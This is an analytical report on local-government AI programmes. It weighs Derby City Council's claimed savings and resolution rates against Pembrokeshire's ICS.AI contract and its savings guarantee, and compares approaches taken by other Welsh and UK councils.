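Derby City Council reported that 77 per cent of residents who gave feedback about Darcie on the website described their experience as positive. The web accounts for only about 7 per cent of the contacts in ICS.AI's case study, so the figure leaves out the service that most people use. The council did not say how many people responded. Slides from ICS.AI's online event the previous July, *Derby City Council AI Transformation Showcase* (2025), also gave 77 per cent, so the council's newer announcement may repeat an old result.

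People choose whether to answer a survey, and this can bias the result. Someone who closes the chat in frustration may never see the questions, which would make the result too favourable, while people with a grievance may be keener to respond, which would make it too unfavourable. Asking a random sample of callers a few days later whether they had solved their problem would avoid most of this bias.

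ICS.AI's written account of the *Derby City Council AI Transformation Showcase* mentions only 50 formal complaints in two years. Few people would go to the effort of making one over a bad phone call, though. The early service drew enough complaints for the council to set up a customer focus group, and councillors have told meetings about residents who struggled to get through.

Paul Simpson, Derby's chief executive, told Computer Weekly that some people with poor experiences had asked questions too complex for the assistant, and that the council needed to keep explaining what the assistant could do. Derby City Council's *Meet Darcie our digital helper* still advises web users to start with phrases such as "How do I", use at least four words and avoid personalising the question, which may be difficult for residents whose problem is personal.

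Darcie has also had trouble with local speech. BBC News' *Council AI helper struggling to grasp local dialect* reports that a Radio Derby presenter with a strong Derbyshire accent rang the upgraded assistant, which misunderstood her several times. Dhindsa mentioned difficulties with words such as "mardy", meaning moaning or bad-tempered, and "duck", a term of affection, but said that staff were teaching Darcie local phrases and that people could still reach the council by other means.

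Matthew Holmes, a Conservative councillor, told the scrutiny meeting in January 2026 that many elderly residents wanted to speak to a person. Slater (2026), in *AI used to fill 100 vacant jobs and save Derby City Council*, reported Dhindsa's reply that Darcie was dealing with 56 per cent of telephone enquiries and taking a great deal of pressure off staff. This reply addresses workload but does not show how older callers fare, and the overall rate could stay high even if Darcie served them badly.

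Brammall said in ICS.AI's *Derby City Council's AI Transformation Recognised on ITV* that Darcie could detect when someone was vulnerable, distressed or frustrated and pass them to a colleague. Derby could test this by checking how many such callers Darcie misses.

Another Conservative, Jonathan Smale, had "grave concerns" about using AI in social care, where a mistake could endanger someone's life. Baggy Shanker, then the council's leader, accepted there were risks and said the council would manage them. Andrew Appleyard, the director of adult social care, later said staff would always make the decisions.

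### Has Derby saved £12 million?

The council and ICS.AI have usually said that the AI programme has "identified" £12 million or £12.25 million of savings, which can mean only that they have estimated them. But on 12 January 2026, Simpson told the scrutiny committee that the £12 million "has been delivered". Four months later, the council went back to "identified" in its announcement about Darcie and Ali.

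The breakdown has changed since the original forecast, as the table shows. The July 2025 figures come from Brammall's presentation at the showcase event.

| Area | Forecast, December 2023 | July 2025 | ICS.AI case study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult social care | £8.9m | £6m target, £2m achieved | £6m |
| Customer enquiries | £1m | £1m | £1.9m |
| Debt management | £0.9m | £0.9m | £0.9m |
| Staff assistant and wider staff savings | £0.5m | £2.8m | Not listed |
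| Children's services | £0.95m | £1m target | Not listed |
| Total stated | £12.25m | £7.5m identified | £12m identified |

The rise from £7.5 million to £12 million comes mostly from adult social care, which went from £2 million to £6 million. CCIN (2025), a network of co-operative councils, reported in August 2025 that Derby had saved £2 million in adult care so far that year and projected £6 million by the end of the year. The case study lists the full £6 million as "identified", and no later council figure for savings achieved in adult care has been found. The other £4 million, a third of the £12 million total, therefore depends on whether the projection came true.

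The next largest item is staff productivity, which grew from £0.5 million to £2.8 million between the forecast and July 2025. One employee said at the showcase event that Perrie, the staff assistant, probably saved an hour a day. Saving that time lowers spending only if the council then needs fewer staff, less overtime or fewer temporary workers.

Simpson said that Perrie had allowed the council to remove 100 vacant posts from its budget, with no redundancy costs. In Slater's report, he did not say how much this saved. If the £2.8 million is the saving from these posts, it comes to £28,000 each. That is a believable cost for a junior employee, but it could be a coincidence.

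Derby had also cut vacant posts for other reasons. BBC News' *City council outlines further cuts and job losses* reported in late 2024 that the council would lose more than 100 jobs to save about £4 million. Most were already vacant, and about 38 were compulsory redundancies. These posts may overlap with those the council attributes to AI, in which case it has presented the same saving as both a response to a budget gap and an achievement of AI. The 2024 cuts imply a saving of roughly £40,000 a post, or £4 million for 100 posts.

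Removing an empty post also saves less than it seems to. The council was not paying a salary for it, so removing it lowers the budget but may not lower spending, unless an agency worker had been covering the job. The council does avoid the cost of filling the post later, which is a real benefit if AI made filling it unnecessary.

Derby's accounts provide a rough check on the total. Derby City Council's *Final Statement of Accounts 2024* shows that the whole council achieved £8.121 million of planned savings in 2024-25 and needed another £9.9 million in 2025-26. The council later said it had met the second year's target in full, which makes about £18 million over the two years.

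If the £12 million consisted entirely of planned budget savings from those years, AI would account for two-thirds of everything the council saved. The job cuts announced in late 2024 would account for another £4 million, unless they overlapped with the AI savings. That would leave only about £2 million for all other savings over the two years, which is possible but unlikely.

More likely, the £12 million includes benefits that never appeared as budget savings. Haynes listed five kinds of benefit that Derby would count, including staff time and "cost avoidance", which means preventing future spending. Adult social care was the main cause of a £4 million overspend on services in 2024-25, and the overspend might have been larger without AI. But nobody can observe what Derby would have spent otherwise, so any estimate of the saving depends on the council's assumptions.

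Derby's finance staff track the benefits against a baseline from the start of the programme, which is better than relying on the supplier's estimates. The council has not published the calculations, and no independent audit of the £12 million has been found. AI has plausibly saved several million pounds, since the council included it in its plans and met its overall targets. The public evidence does not establish that AI saves Derby £12 million a year, or that it has reduced spending by that much in total.

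The phone and web assistants account for a small part of the claim. Published sources link only their original £200,000 a year to particular agency jobs. The draft budget for 2024-25 included another £275,000 from managing customer enquiries, and ICS.AI now credits the contact centre with £1.9 million. Neither the company nor the council appears to have explained how the figure grew so much.

### What carries over to Pembrokeshire?

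Derby's council runs much the same services as Pembrokeshire's. Callers in both places will ask about bins, council tax and social care, so Derby's experience with routine questions is relevant. Pembrokeshire is also starting with generative AI and can learn from the mistakes Derby has found over two years. It can reasonably expect its system to resolve around 50 per cent of English-language enquiries, provided that it counts enquiries as Derby does and keeps its web pages accurate.

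Derby's savings are harder to apply to Pembrokeshire. Darcie took about 765,000 calls between May 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 460,000 a year, twice the number ICS.AI expects in Pembrokeshire. If savings were proportional to calls, Derby's original £200,000 would equate to about £100,000 in Pembrokeshire. Even that may be too high, because Ali's calls also contributed to Derby's saving.

Most of Derby's forecast savings were in adult social care, with care reviews expected to save the most. Pembrokeshire's announced first phase includes a note-taking tool that social workers could use, but no system for reviewing care packages. A later phase may include one.

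Pembrokeshire is rural, so someone on the edge of the county who cannot get a useful answer by phone could face a long journey to the council's offices, while a Derby resident may live a short bus ride away. Text messages with links will also be less useful to callers with a poor mobile signal, so a resolution rate that counts every link as a success could be more misleading in Pembrokeshire than in Derby.

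The biggest difference between Derby and Pembrokeshire is language. Derby offers Darcie in nine languages besides English, each with its own phone number, whereas in Pembrokeshire Welsh has to share the English number. A Radio Derby journalist who speaks Polish described the Polish version as almost a word-for-word translation of the English, and said it was not flawless but worked well for simple queries. The Polish version would be a useful extra for a Polish speaker in Derby, but Welsh speakers in Pembrokeshire have a legal right to the complete automated service.

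No resolution rates for Derby's other languages have been found, so its record is little guide to how the assistant will perform in Welsh. Even in English, Derby's assistant still had trouble with local words and accents after two years of use. Pembrokeshire's will have to handle regional speech in both languages, with far fewer Welsh calls to learn from.

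## Will the savings cover the cost?

Pembrokeshire will pay £4.95 million for the programme, according to ICS.AI's announcement. The company expects savings and efficiencies of £3.3 million to £6.7 million "once fully implemented", and it guarantees a minimum of £2.5 million if the council makes the agreed changes. ICS.AI did not say whether the savings figures are yearly or totals, and searches found no council document that clarifies this. The programme could cover its cost within the initial three years if the figures are yearly, but it may never do so if they are totals.

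### Yearly savings or a total?

The wording suggests a yearly figure, because "once fully implemented" more naturally describes the rate of saving when every system is running than a total over three years.

In June 2025 ICS.AI offered qualifying councils guaranteed savings of at least £5 million a year, according to its announcement *ICS.AI client Derby City Council announces £7.5M AI savings* (2025). It based that amount on a council with 4,000 staff and 250,000 residents, and said the guarantee would rise or fall with a council's size. Pembrokeshire has half as many residents, so its guarantee would be £2.5 million a year if scaled by population alone.

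That match could be a coincidence. Scaling by staff instead would give Pembrokeshire, which has 6,100 employees, a guarantee of about £7.6 million a year. ICS.AI also said smaller councils could expect guarantees from about £3 million a year, so £2.5 million a year would be below its advertised minimum.

The same announcement claims a return on investment of over 300 per cent for most councils. Return on investment normally means the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost. If £6.7 million is a total, Pembrokeshire's best possible return is 35 per cent. If it is yearly and lasts three full years, the return is 306 per cent. The yearly reading fits ICS.AI's usual offer much better, although a sales claim is not proof of what the contract means.

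It also makes the programme's task harder. Yearly savings of £3.3 million to £6.7 million would be about 1 to 2 per cent of the council's total spending, based on the budget that Sinclair reported. Even the lower figure is larger than the overspend that led to September's spending freeze.

### How long would the programme take to pay for itself?

The table shows the calculation for both readings, excluding any costs of the council's own. The last row assumes no benefits in the first half of the three-year term and full benefits from then on.

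| | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | £3.3m | £6.7m | £2.5m |
| If a total: gain or loss after the £4.95m price | £1.65m loss | £1.75m gain | £2.45m loss |
| If yearly: time at full benefit to repay the price | 18 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| If yearly, with 18 months at full benefit: gain or loss | Break-even | £5.1m gain | £1.2m loss |

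If the savings figures are totals, the guaranteed minimum covers about half the price, and the council roughly breaks even at the middle of the expected range. If they are yearly, the result depends mostly on when the savings start. The contract began on 24 August 2026, so if full benefits start in late February 2028, the council would have 18 months to recover the price. Derby's upgraded phone assistant arrived about a year late. A similar delay in Pembrokeshire would cut that to six months, worth £1.65 million at the lower estimate.

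The last row of the table is slightly pessimistic because some systems will start saving money sooner. A 12-month extension would add another year of benefits, but also fees that neither the council nor ICS.AI has published.

The council will have costs of its own too. Staff need training, somebody has to keep the web pages accurate in two languages, and technicians have to connect older databases. The full sum is therefore:

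net result = savings received − £4.95 million − the council's own costs

Monmouthshire County Council's figures for a different AI programme suggest how large the last item can be. Owen reported that the council is paying £596,654 over three years for its share of a scheme with three neighbours. It also set aside £200,000 to help services use the new systems, £34,000 for a "digital front door" for residents' enquiries and £20,500 for Microsoft data software. These extras add 43 per cent to the council's contribution. The same proportion would add £2.1 million to Pembrokeshire's costs, although ICS.AI's price may already include much of the training and support.

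Extra costs matter most if the savings figures are totals rather than yearly amounts. In that case, £1.75 million of spending by the council itself would cancel out the gain at the upper estimate. If the savings are yearly, an extra £1 million would delay payback by less than four months, even at the lower estimate. If the announced price includes VAT that the council can reclaim, the result would improve by £825,000.

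### What would make the guarantee binding?

ICS.AI sells the guarantee as part of a standard package. It launched its "guaranteed savings commercial model" in January 2026. In *ICS.AI ends “Pilot Purgatory” with UK’s first guaranteed-savings AI Operating Model* (2026), its chief executive, Martin Neale, called the return "provable and guaranteed". The announcement does not explain how a council would prove the return, or what ICS.AI pays if the savings fall short.

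To qualify for the £5 million guarantee advertised in 2025, a council had to provide social care and commit to the process that ICS.AI developed at Derby. A condition like Pembrokeshire's is reasonable, because software cannot save much in a department that doesn't change how it works, but it could lead to disputes. If the council agreed to merge two administrative teams by April but finished in September, after talks with staff, the guarantee might shrink by five months' savings or lapse. The contract needs to list the changes, give a date for each and specify what happens if either side is late.

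It also needs a reliable baseline. If staff estimated in a workshop that a letter took 20 minutes, and the new system cut that to ten, the council would appear to save about 8,300 hours a year on 50,000 letters. If timing the work showed that a letter really took 14 minutes, the saving would be about 3,300 hours, so more than half of the apparent saving would have come from the wrong estimate.

ICS.AI and the council officers who recommended the purchase both have an interest in a high savings figure, so the contract should name who measures the savings. The council's finance team could approve each saving before it counts, and an outside auditor could check a sample.

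The contract must also define what counts as a saving. *The unified AI platform* (2025), a listing for a webinar with ICS.AI from Socitm, a professional body for public-sector technology staff, promoted Derby's £7.5 million as "bankable savings", which suggests money. But Think Digital Partners reported that ICS.AI, when promoting its staff assistant, said councils could convert productivity gains into "significant savings or enhanced service delivery". Better service is a real benefit, but it doesn't give the council money to pay for the programme. Pembrokeshire's guarantee covers "savings and efficiencies", so ICS.AI might meet it largely by freeing staff time.

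Council tax debt raises a similar problem. If the debt recovery system collects £500,000 that the council would otherwise have written off, the council is £500,000 better off, although its spending has not fallen. If those households would have paid six months later anyway, the council has gained only the use of the money for six months. Both cases would count as a £500,000 benefit under a contract that included all the debt collected.

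The word "underwritten" does not make clear what ICS.AI would owe if savings fell short. If they reached only £1.5 million, the company might pay the missing £1 million in cash, reduce its fees, or keep working without charge until savings reached the guaranteed amount. Only cash or lower fees would help the budget straight away. If the guarantee applied each year for three years, it would total £7.5 million, more than the council is paying, so ICS.AI would have good reason to cap its liability.

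Warwickshire County Council's Cabinet considered a clearer rule for up to £730,000 of AI spending. According to Open Council Network's *Developing a Programme of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Projects*, every project that used the money would have to deliver financial savings towards the council's medium-term budget plan, and councillors would receive quarterly updates. Pembrokeshire could report its results through its Transformation and Innovation Board, which already updates Cabinet twice a year, according to Tenby Today's *Transformation and Innovation Board update for Pembrokeshire council*.

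### When does saved time become money?

A cashable saving lowers what the council spends. If software lets a team manage without an agency worker, the council stops paying the agency, and the saving appears in the accounts.

Savings from avoided hiring are less certain because, as with Derby's vacant posts, the council saves money only if it would otherwise have filled the job. Torfaen, in south-east Wales, has put £516,000 from its reserves towards the shared programme that Monmouthshire joined. One of the programme's aims is to "manage the pressures of vacant roles", according to the Abergavenny Chronicle's *AI could help councils manage pressures caused by staff vacancies*. Torfaen may get more work done that way without reducing its spending.

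Of the three, freed time helps the budget least, though it may be the most useful to residents. A social worker who spends less time typing can make another visit, but the council's pay bill stays the same.

A system that saves ten minutes on each of 50,000 tasks a year would save about 8,300 hours. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year after holidays, that equals about five posts. At £35,000 a post, including pension and National Insurance, the time saved would be worth roughly £180,000 a year.

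The council saves that money only if it cuts five posts or stops paying for the same number of hours of agency work or overtime. If the tasks are spread across 500 people, each gains a little over 20 minutes a week, and the council can't cut their pay for that. To save money, it would have to move similar tasks into fewer teams and then make those teams smaller. ICS.AI's "agreed changes" may well include this reorganisation.

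The phone assistant has an advantage here because call handling is already concentrated in one place. If it resolved half of 230,000 calls, and each would have taken an adviser five minutes, it would free about 9,600 hours. That equals six posts, worth £210,000 a year on the same assumptions. Even the lower savings estimate would have to come almost entirely from other systems.

ICS.AI's own forecasts seem to allow for time savings that don't reduce spending. In 2025 the company said its staff assistant could save each employee up to a day a week, and projected savings of £5 million for a mid-sized council. A day a week across 4,000 staff equals 800 full-time posts, which would cost £28 million at £35,000 each. ICS.AI therefore assumed that most employees would save much less than a day a week, or that most of the time saved would go into other work.

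The share of Pembrokeshire's estimated benefits that must be cashable to cover the cost depends on whether the estimates are yearly or totals, and on how long the full benefits last. If the lower estimate of £3.3 million is yearly and the benefits begin on the first day, half of it would cover the contract's average annual cost of £1.65 million. A quarter of the upper estimate would be enough. If full yearly benefits last for only 18 months, all of the lower estimate or about half of the upper one would have to be cashable. If the estimates are totals, £3.3 million would not cover the price even if all of it were cashable.

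### What have government trials and audits found?

Several government departments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. It does many of the same office tasks as ICS.AI's product.

The largest trial gave Copilot licences to 20,000 employees, including some at the Welsh Government, according to the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but their estimates are hard to check because the trial had no formal comparison group.

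The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) improved on this by surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without the software. After allowing for differences in jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. But participants had still volunteered or been nominated, and both groups estimated their own time. The trial also excluded front-line staff, such as those in Jobcentres.

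Users in the DWP trial often used the time they saved for project work, planning or support for senior managers. This may have been a good use of it, but the evaluation did not measure whether the department spent less. If 3,000 Pembrokeshire employees each saved 19 minutes of a 7.4-hour day, the time would equal 128 posts, or £4.5 million a year at £35,000 each. That figure is well within ICS.AI's range, but the council might not spend any less.

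The Department for Business and Trade counted time savings more strictly. In a three-month pilot with 1,000 Copilot licences, it treated time as lost when staff did not use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had the software. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on written work, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer than before. It found no evidence that the saved time had improved productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement either, but the department interviewed only six of them. It left value for money to a later study.

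Welsh councils also report their gains in hours. Swansea estimates that AI saved 5,400 staff hours in four weeks, ITPro reported. About 3,500 people at the council use Copilot. If the estimate covers all of them, each saved about an hour and a half over the four weeks, or less than five minutes per working day. Swansea has also paid for training and a support partner, and an estimate in hours doesn't account for those costs.

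The Ministry of Justice has published an estimate much like the ten-minute example. Probation officers use its tool, Justice Transcribe, to record and summarise meetings. In *Justice Transcribe Data* (August 2026), officials multiplied 1.2 million meetings by an assumed saving of ten minutes each to get about 200,000 hours. They called the result illustrative because it doesn't account for the length of the meetings or the quality of the summaries.

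An earlier release, in June, forecast a saving of 450,000 hours a year, which the Ministry of Justice described as a modelled estimate, not a measurement of time saved. The number of meetings rose by about 400,000 in the eight weeks between the dates the two releases cover. At that pace, a saving of ten minutes per meeting would give about 430,000 hours a year, so the tool's use is close to the forecast. The ten minutes is still an assumption, and if the true average were five, the saving would halve.

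The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK government spending, cited the tool as a good example in October 2026. Its *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* listed the benefits as less time spent writing notes, better notes and better conversations with people on probation, but gave no figure for lower spending. Another NAO report that month, described in *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, covered a machine-learning model that identifies child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that the model has saved staff time equal to 49 full-time employees and kept another 715 cases a month out of arrears, which helps families whether or not the department spends less on pay.

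HMRC similarly moved about 400 staff to more complex work after its "Ask HMRC" digital assistant helped to free them, according to a government statement in Wired-Gov's *£16 billion productivity boost delivers better value and better services for taxpayers*. The government reported £9 billion of efficiencies and £7 billion of savings separately across departments, whereas ICS.AI has published only a combined figure for Pembrokeshire.

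Large digital programmes have also missed financial forecasts. The courts service in England and Wales introduced 14 digital services between 2016 and 2025, but they saved less than the £2.3 billion forecast in 2019, according to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Justice Overview 2024-25* (2025). That programme was far larger than Pembrokeshire's and mostly did not involve generative AI, so it is a better guide to the risk of late or incomplete change than to how well Pembrokeshire's software will work.

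Private organisations have had similar trouble. A survey by the research firm Gartner found that only 3 per cent of organisations had achieved the cost savings they wanted through AI productivity gains, according to ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*. Some of the other 97 per cent may still have saved money, since an organisation that wanted £10 million and saved £6 million would not be counted in the 3 per cent.

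AI tools seem to save office staff some time, though probably less than enthusiastic users believe. None of these trials tracked whether the time saved reduced the pay bill. They therefore cannot show that Pembrokeshire will fail to save money, but they give little support to a forecast that counts every hour saved as money saved.

### What could the programme mean for jobs?

If the council saved £3.3 million a year from pay alone, it would need about 94 fewer posts at £35,000 each. It would need 191 fewer to reach the upper estimate, or about 3 per cent of its workforce, and 71 fewer to reach the guaranteed minimum. The real numbers should be lower, because some of the benefit may come from collecting more council tax, ending other software contracts or buying less from outside firms.

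Searches found no published promise from the council to its staff about jobs under the programme. In June 2025, ICS.AI announced that its platform was designed to "augment – not replace – human support". This is how the supplier intends customers to use the product, and it does not bind the council as an employer.

The council could avoid many redundancies by reducing agency work and not replacing some people who leave. If one employee in ten left each year, it would have about 600 vacancies a year. But a school cook's departure does not help if the time saved is in the council tax office, so some staff would need to retrain and move. Redundancies would save money sooner, though the council would first have to cover the redundancy payments.

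The UK government expects digital technology and AI to bring efficiencies of £45 billion a year. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* advises departments to work out in advance which staff and skills they will need to achieve these efficiencies. Pembrokeshire could plan in a similar way by publishing, for each system, how many hours it expects to free and how it intends to use them.

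Welsh law gives staff a say in some of these decisions. Under the Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023, councils must seek consensus or compromise with their recognised trade unions when they set their well-being objectives, the long-term goals that Welsh public bodies must adopt. They must do the same when they make strategic decisions about how to meet those goals. The council must consult the unions while it is still forming its plans and give them enough information to consider the plans properly.

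Adopting a programme that changes phone lines, inboxes and social care records looks like a strategic decision, although the council could argue that buying software is an operational matter. Searches found no public record of talks with unions before the contract began in August. The Act does not give unions a veto, so the council can go ahead without their agreement if it has genuinely tried to reach one.

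Under UK employment law, the council must start consulting staff representatives at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect if it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days. The minimum is 45 days if it proposes 100 or more.

If the agreed changes include cutting posts, consulting staff may delay the cuts or lead the council to keep some of the jobs. Unless the contract allows for that, the council could lose part of its £2.5 million guarantee.

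## Is this the most comprehensive AI programme in Welsh local government?

ICS.AI made this claim in its announcement and did not define "comprehensive". The word could mean costing the most, covering the most services, doing the most work within each service, or reaching the most people. Pembrokeshire has a good case on cost and on the number of services planned. But four councils in south-east Wales have a joint programme that would serve more than three times as many residents.

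There may be no official list to check the claim against. An all-Wales survey of public-sector AI opened in January 2026, and Giles (2026), in *AI Landscape Survey*, named Pembrokeshire among the participants. The organisers planned to use the answers for a register of AI activity. In May, officials refused a freedom of information request for the results because they were still checking them. Their reply, *ATISN 26926* (Welsh Government, 2026), gave no publication date for the review that would contain the findings.

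The programme may also have little competition in Wales. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University spent 18 months assessing 208 councils for *AI Readiness of UK LAs 2025*. According to Morning Star's *AI adopted more rapidly in Scottish councils*, they found that Welsh councils were still at an early stage with AI, while almost a third of Scotland's 32 councils were piloting or using it.

### The Gwent programme

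Newport, Monmouthshire, Torfaen and Blaenau Gwent run much of their technology through a partnership called the Shared Resource Service (SRS). Its three-year AI programme includes tools for staff, a service for residents' enquiries and a system that combines records about children.

The staff tools will be in an "AI Management Hub", where employees can summarise, translate and redact documents. The SRS wants the hub to replace the free AI tools staff use now. An employee who pastes a resident's letter into a free chatbot may be sending personal details to a company that has no contract with the council.

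The "Digital Front Door" will use AI to help handle residents' enquiries, so it is the closest equivalent to Pembrokeshire's phone and web assistants. Torfaen expects it to let people contact the council when it suits them. The published descriptions do not say whether it will answer phone calls.

The children's system, the Single View of Child, goes further than anything in Pembrokeshire's announced first phase. Owen reported that a product called ClearCore will clean and match records from different sources, and Microsoft Fabric will then analyse them. Each council will have a dashboard, and staff will also be able to see the information across the region. Mary Ann Brocklesby, Monmouthshire's leader, said the councils would know when a child had reached a "trigger point" and could support the family before a crisis.

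The system may also use predictive analytics, which finds patterns in past cases to estimate who is likely to need help. Even an accurate model can raise many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 children will reach a crisis, and the model correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the others. Of the 585 children flagged, 495 would not be heading for a crisis, so fewer than one in six flags would be right. These false alarms could harm families if they led to investigations, though an offer of help might do no harm.

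### What does the Gwent programme cost?

Owen put the total at £2.47 million in June 2026, while the Abergavenny Chronicle later reported £2.6 million. Monmouthshire's published contribution probably explains the difference. The table adds up the items listed in Monmouthshire County Council's *Building the Foundations for a Data and AI Enabled Council* (2026) and multiplies each running total by four, assuming the councils pay equal shares.

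| Items included | Monmouthshire | Four equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI programme and first phase of data work, over three years | £596,654 | £2.39m |
| Plus Microsoft Fabric in the first year | £617,154 | £2.47m |
| Plus AI usage charges for the Digital Front Door in the first year | £651,154 | £2.60m |
| Plus money to help services adopt the systems | £851,154 | £3.40m |

The second and third rows match the two reported totals, so the later total probably just adds the usage charges. Neither total covers Fabric or the usage charges after the first year, when Monmouthshire will pay for them from its ordinary budget. If those costs stayed the same, they would add about £436,000 across the four councils over the next two years.

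Torfaen's contribution of £516,000 does not fit the pattern. It is about £81,000 less than Monmouthshire's basic share, perhaps because Torfaen is paying for some of the data work separately.

A third figure, £1.272 million, is the first-year cost of the SRS's contract with Amazon, or £318,000 per partner. Monmouthshire's first-year contribution of £462,654 would cover its share, so the contract is very probably part of the £2.6 million. An Abergavenny Chronicle article counted Gwent Police among the partners, but Cwmbran Life reported that the force had left the SRS at the end of June and was not part of the AI project. Dividing £1.272 million by £318,000 gives exactly four partners, which supports Cwmbran Life's report.

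### Amazon and the staged approvals

The SRS chose Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, without a competition. Its legal reason, Cwmbran Life reported, was that the councils' systems are too closely integrated with their existing providers for competitive bidding to work. The award notice, copied on the contract-tracking website Stotles as *AI Foundation and Digital Front Door Services*, lists the full £1.272 million and schedules the hub, the staff tools and an initial version of the Digital Front Door for the first year.

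The reason is more convincing for the hub, which has to work with the councils' existing data and software, than for the Digital Front Door. Several companies sell assistants for residents, and ICS.AI connected its own to Hillingdon's existing phone system. The reason also becomes stronger each time a council uses it, because each new system built with the same provider makes that provider harder to replace.

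Monmouthshire's cabinet approved its part on 10 June 2026 with conditions. Each AI use case must pass a formal checkpoint before it proceeds, and the data work must pause for a review before anyone proposes a second phase. The cabinet also endorsed the principle that predictive analytics should not replace human accountability for decisions. These checkpoints would let the council stop the Single View of Child if early results were poor, although stopping becomes harder once staff depend on a system.

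Monmouthshire has published far more about its programme than Pembrokeshire has, but the decision was exempt from call-in, so scrutiny councillors could not ask the cabinet to reconsider it.

### Other Welsh councils

Carmarthenshire County Council has introduced AI across its workforce through Microsoft Copilot. Its staff page, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes a pilot of the full product with 200 users and a simpler version, Copilot Chat, for everyone. Nation.Cymru reported that the policy the cabinet approved in January bars staff from putting personal or sensitive data into public tools such as ChatGPT.

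*‘Less admin, more care’* (Delaney, 2026), an article on Microsoft's website, describes the council's chatbot for customer enquiries as a tool that helps staff find answers while a resident waits on the phone. Staff can therefore catch a wrong answer before the resident hears it, which they cannot do with Pembrokeshire's phone assistant.

Carmarthenshire's experience with Welsh is encouraging for Pembrokeshire. Microsoft's Welsh used to be unnatural and often unacceptable, according to Carmarthenshire County Council's *Enterprise-Wide Workforce Productivity Support*, but the council now considers Copilot's Welsh "more than good enough". This is the council's opinion rather than a measured error rate, and it does not show how well software understands spoken Welsh.

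Swansea has more people using AI than any other Welsh council for which figures have been found. It has bought 1,000 full Copilot licences, and another 2,500 staff regularly use Copilot Chat. Delaney reported that the work covers housing, education, customer service and social care. In children's residential care, Swansea already uses AI to check daily records for early signs of risk, which is close to what the Gwent councils are planning.

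In August 2026 Swansea Council published a notice for *Microsoft 365, Copilot and Oracle Digital Skills and Adoption Support* (2026), a contract whose priority is to develop AI agents and teach staff to build and maintain their own. Stotles lists its value as £105,600, about a fiftieth of Pembrokeshire's contract.

Rhondda Cynon Taf has about 350 staff using Copilot. Its head of adult social care said in a Microsoft article that staff complete needs assessments almost four times as fast with the tool. The article gives no details of how the council measured this, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in publishing the claim.

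Flintshire, in north-east Wales, has taken a more cautious approach. In June 2025 a committee recommended adding a project on AI and assistive technology in adult social care to the council's transformation programme, according to Open Council Network's *Strategic Transformation Programme (STP)* (2025). Nine months later the council still had what its governance chief called "a simple ban" on AI. Doyle reported in *Council to ban use of residents' personal data in AI tools* that a draft policy would replace the ban with a list of permitted uses but still stop staff from entering residents' personal data into AI tools.

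Flintshire's draft policy would rule out much of what Pembrokeshire is buying, because a social worker cannot use AI to write up a visit without giving it personal data. Flintshire would need to either exempt its social care project or limit it to uses that don't involve personal data.

The searches found no other Welsh council AI programme of similar size. They did not cover Cardiff, Caerphilly or several other councils, so one of those could have a comparable programme.

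### Renfrewshire's deal with the same supplier

The programme most like Pembrokeshire's is in Renfrewshire, a Scottish council area west of Glasgow with about 185,000 residents. Its council signed a deal worth more than £5 million with ICS.AI in September 2026. The programme has 194 use cases, compared with Pembrokeshire's 108, and its first phase runs until March 2028.

The number of use cases is a poor measure of size because it depends on how people divide up the work. Drafting replies to residents could count as one use case, or as 25 if each service listed it separately. Price is a better measure. At £5 million, Renfrewshire would pay about £27 per resident, while Pembrokeshire is paying about £40 over its initial three years. The two contracts may differ in length and content, but Pembrokeshire could reasonably ask ICS.AI to explain the gap.

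Renfrewshire started with more than 100 potential suppliers and narrowed them to 14 before choosing ICS.AI. This gives Pembrokeshire some reassurance that its supplier can win against competitors, but Renfrewshire judged bids against its own needs, which did not include a phone service in Welsh.

### Three ways to buy AI

The table compares the three main ways the councils have bought AI. The cost per licence comes from Barnsley in northern England, where the council paid £295,000 to renew 1,230 Copilot licences for a year, according to Open Council Network's *Renewal of Copilot Licences* (2025).

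| | One supplier for the whole council | Shared regional platform | General office tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pembrokeshire | Gwent councils | Carmarthenshire, Swansea |
| Cost | About £13 per resident a year | About £2 per resident a year, before local support and later running costs | About £240 per full licence a year |
| Control | The council agrees its priorities with the supplier | Four councils share decisions | Each council chooses its users and builds its own agents |
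| Dependence | ICS.AI, and Microsoft underneath | Amazon, Microsoft and the SRS | Microsoft |
| Published information | Supplier's announcement and a short register entry | Costs by year, conditions and award details | Case studies and some policies and contracts, but few savings figures |

A single supplier can connect the whole process. If a resident reports a problem by phone and then emails about it, one company's systems could keep both messages in the same case, and the council would know which company to contact if the case went missing. Pembrokeshire also has a savings guarantee, and no equivalent has been found in the Gwent programme or the Copilot contracts. But the council depends heavily on a small company. Before the contract ends, it needs to know whether it can take its data, instructions and agent designs to another supplier.

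Sharing a platform spreads the fixed costs. Blaenau Gwent has only about 67,000 residents and would struggle to pay for its own secure AI system. A regional system could also help when a child moves from Newport to Torfaen, because the new council could build on the child's existing file. But one partner can delay the others. The press reported Torfaen's funding decision about four months after Monmouthshire's, and four councils may want different things from the next phase.

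Office tools are the easiest to try and to abandon, because a council that buys licences for a year can renew fewer if staff stop using them. Carmarthenshire, Swansea and Rhondda Cynon Taf also hold joint events where staff learn to write instructions and build agents, so each council learns from the others' mistakes. At Barnsley's price, Pembrokeshire's £1.65 million a year would buy about 6,900 licences, more than one for every employee. But those licences would not include a system to answer the council's phone line, and somebody would still have to build any agents to handle debt or incoming email.

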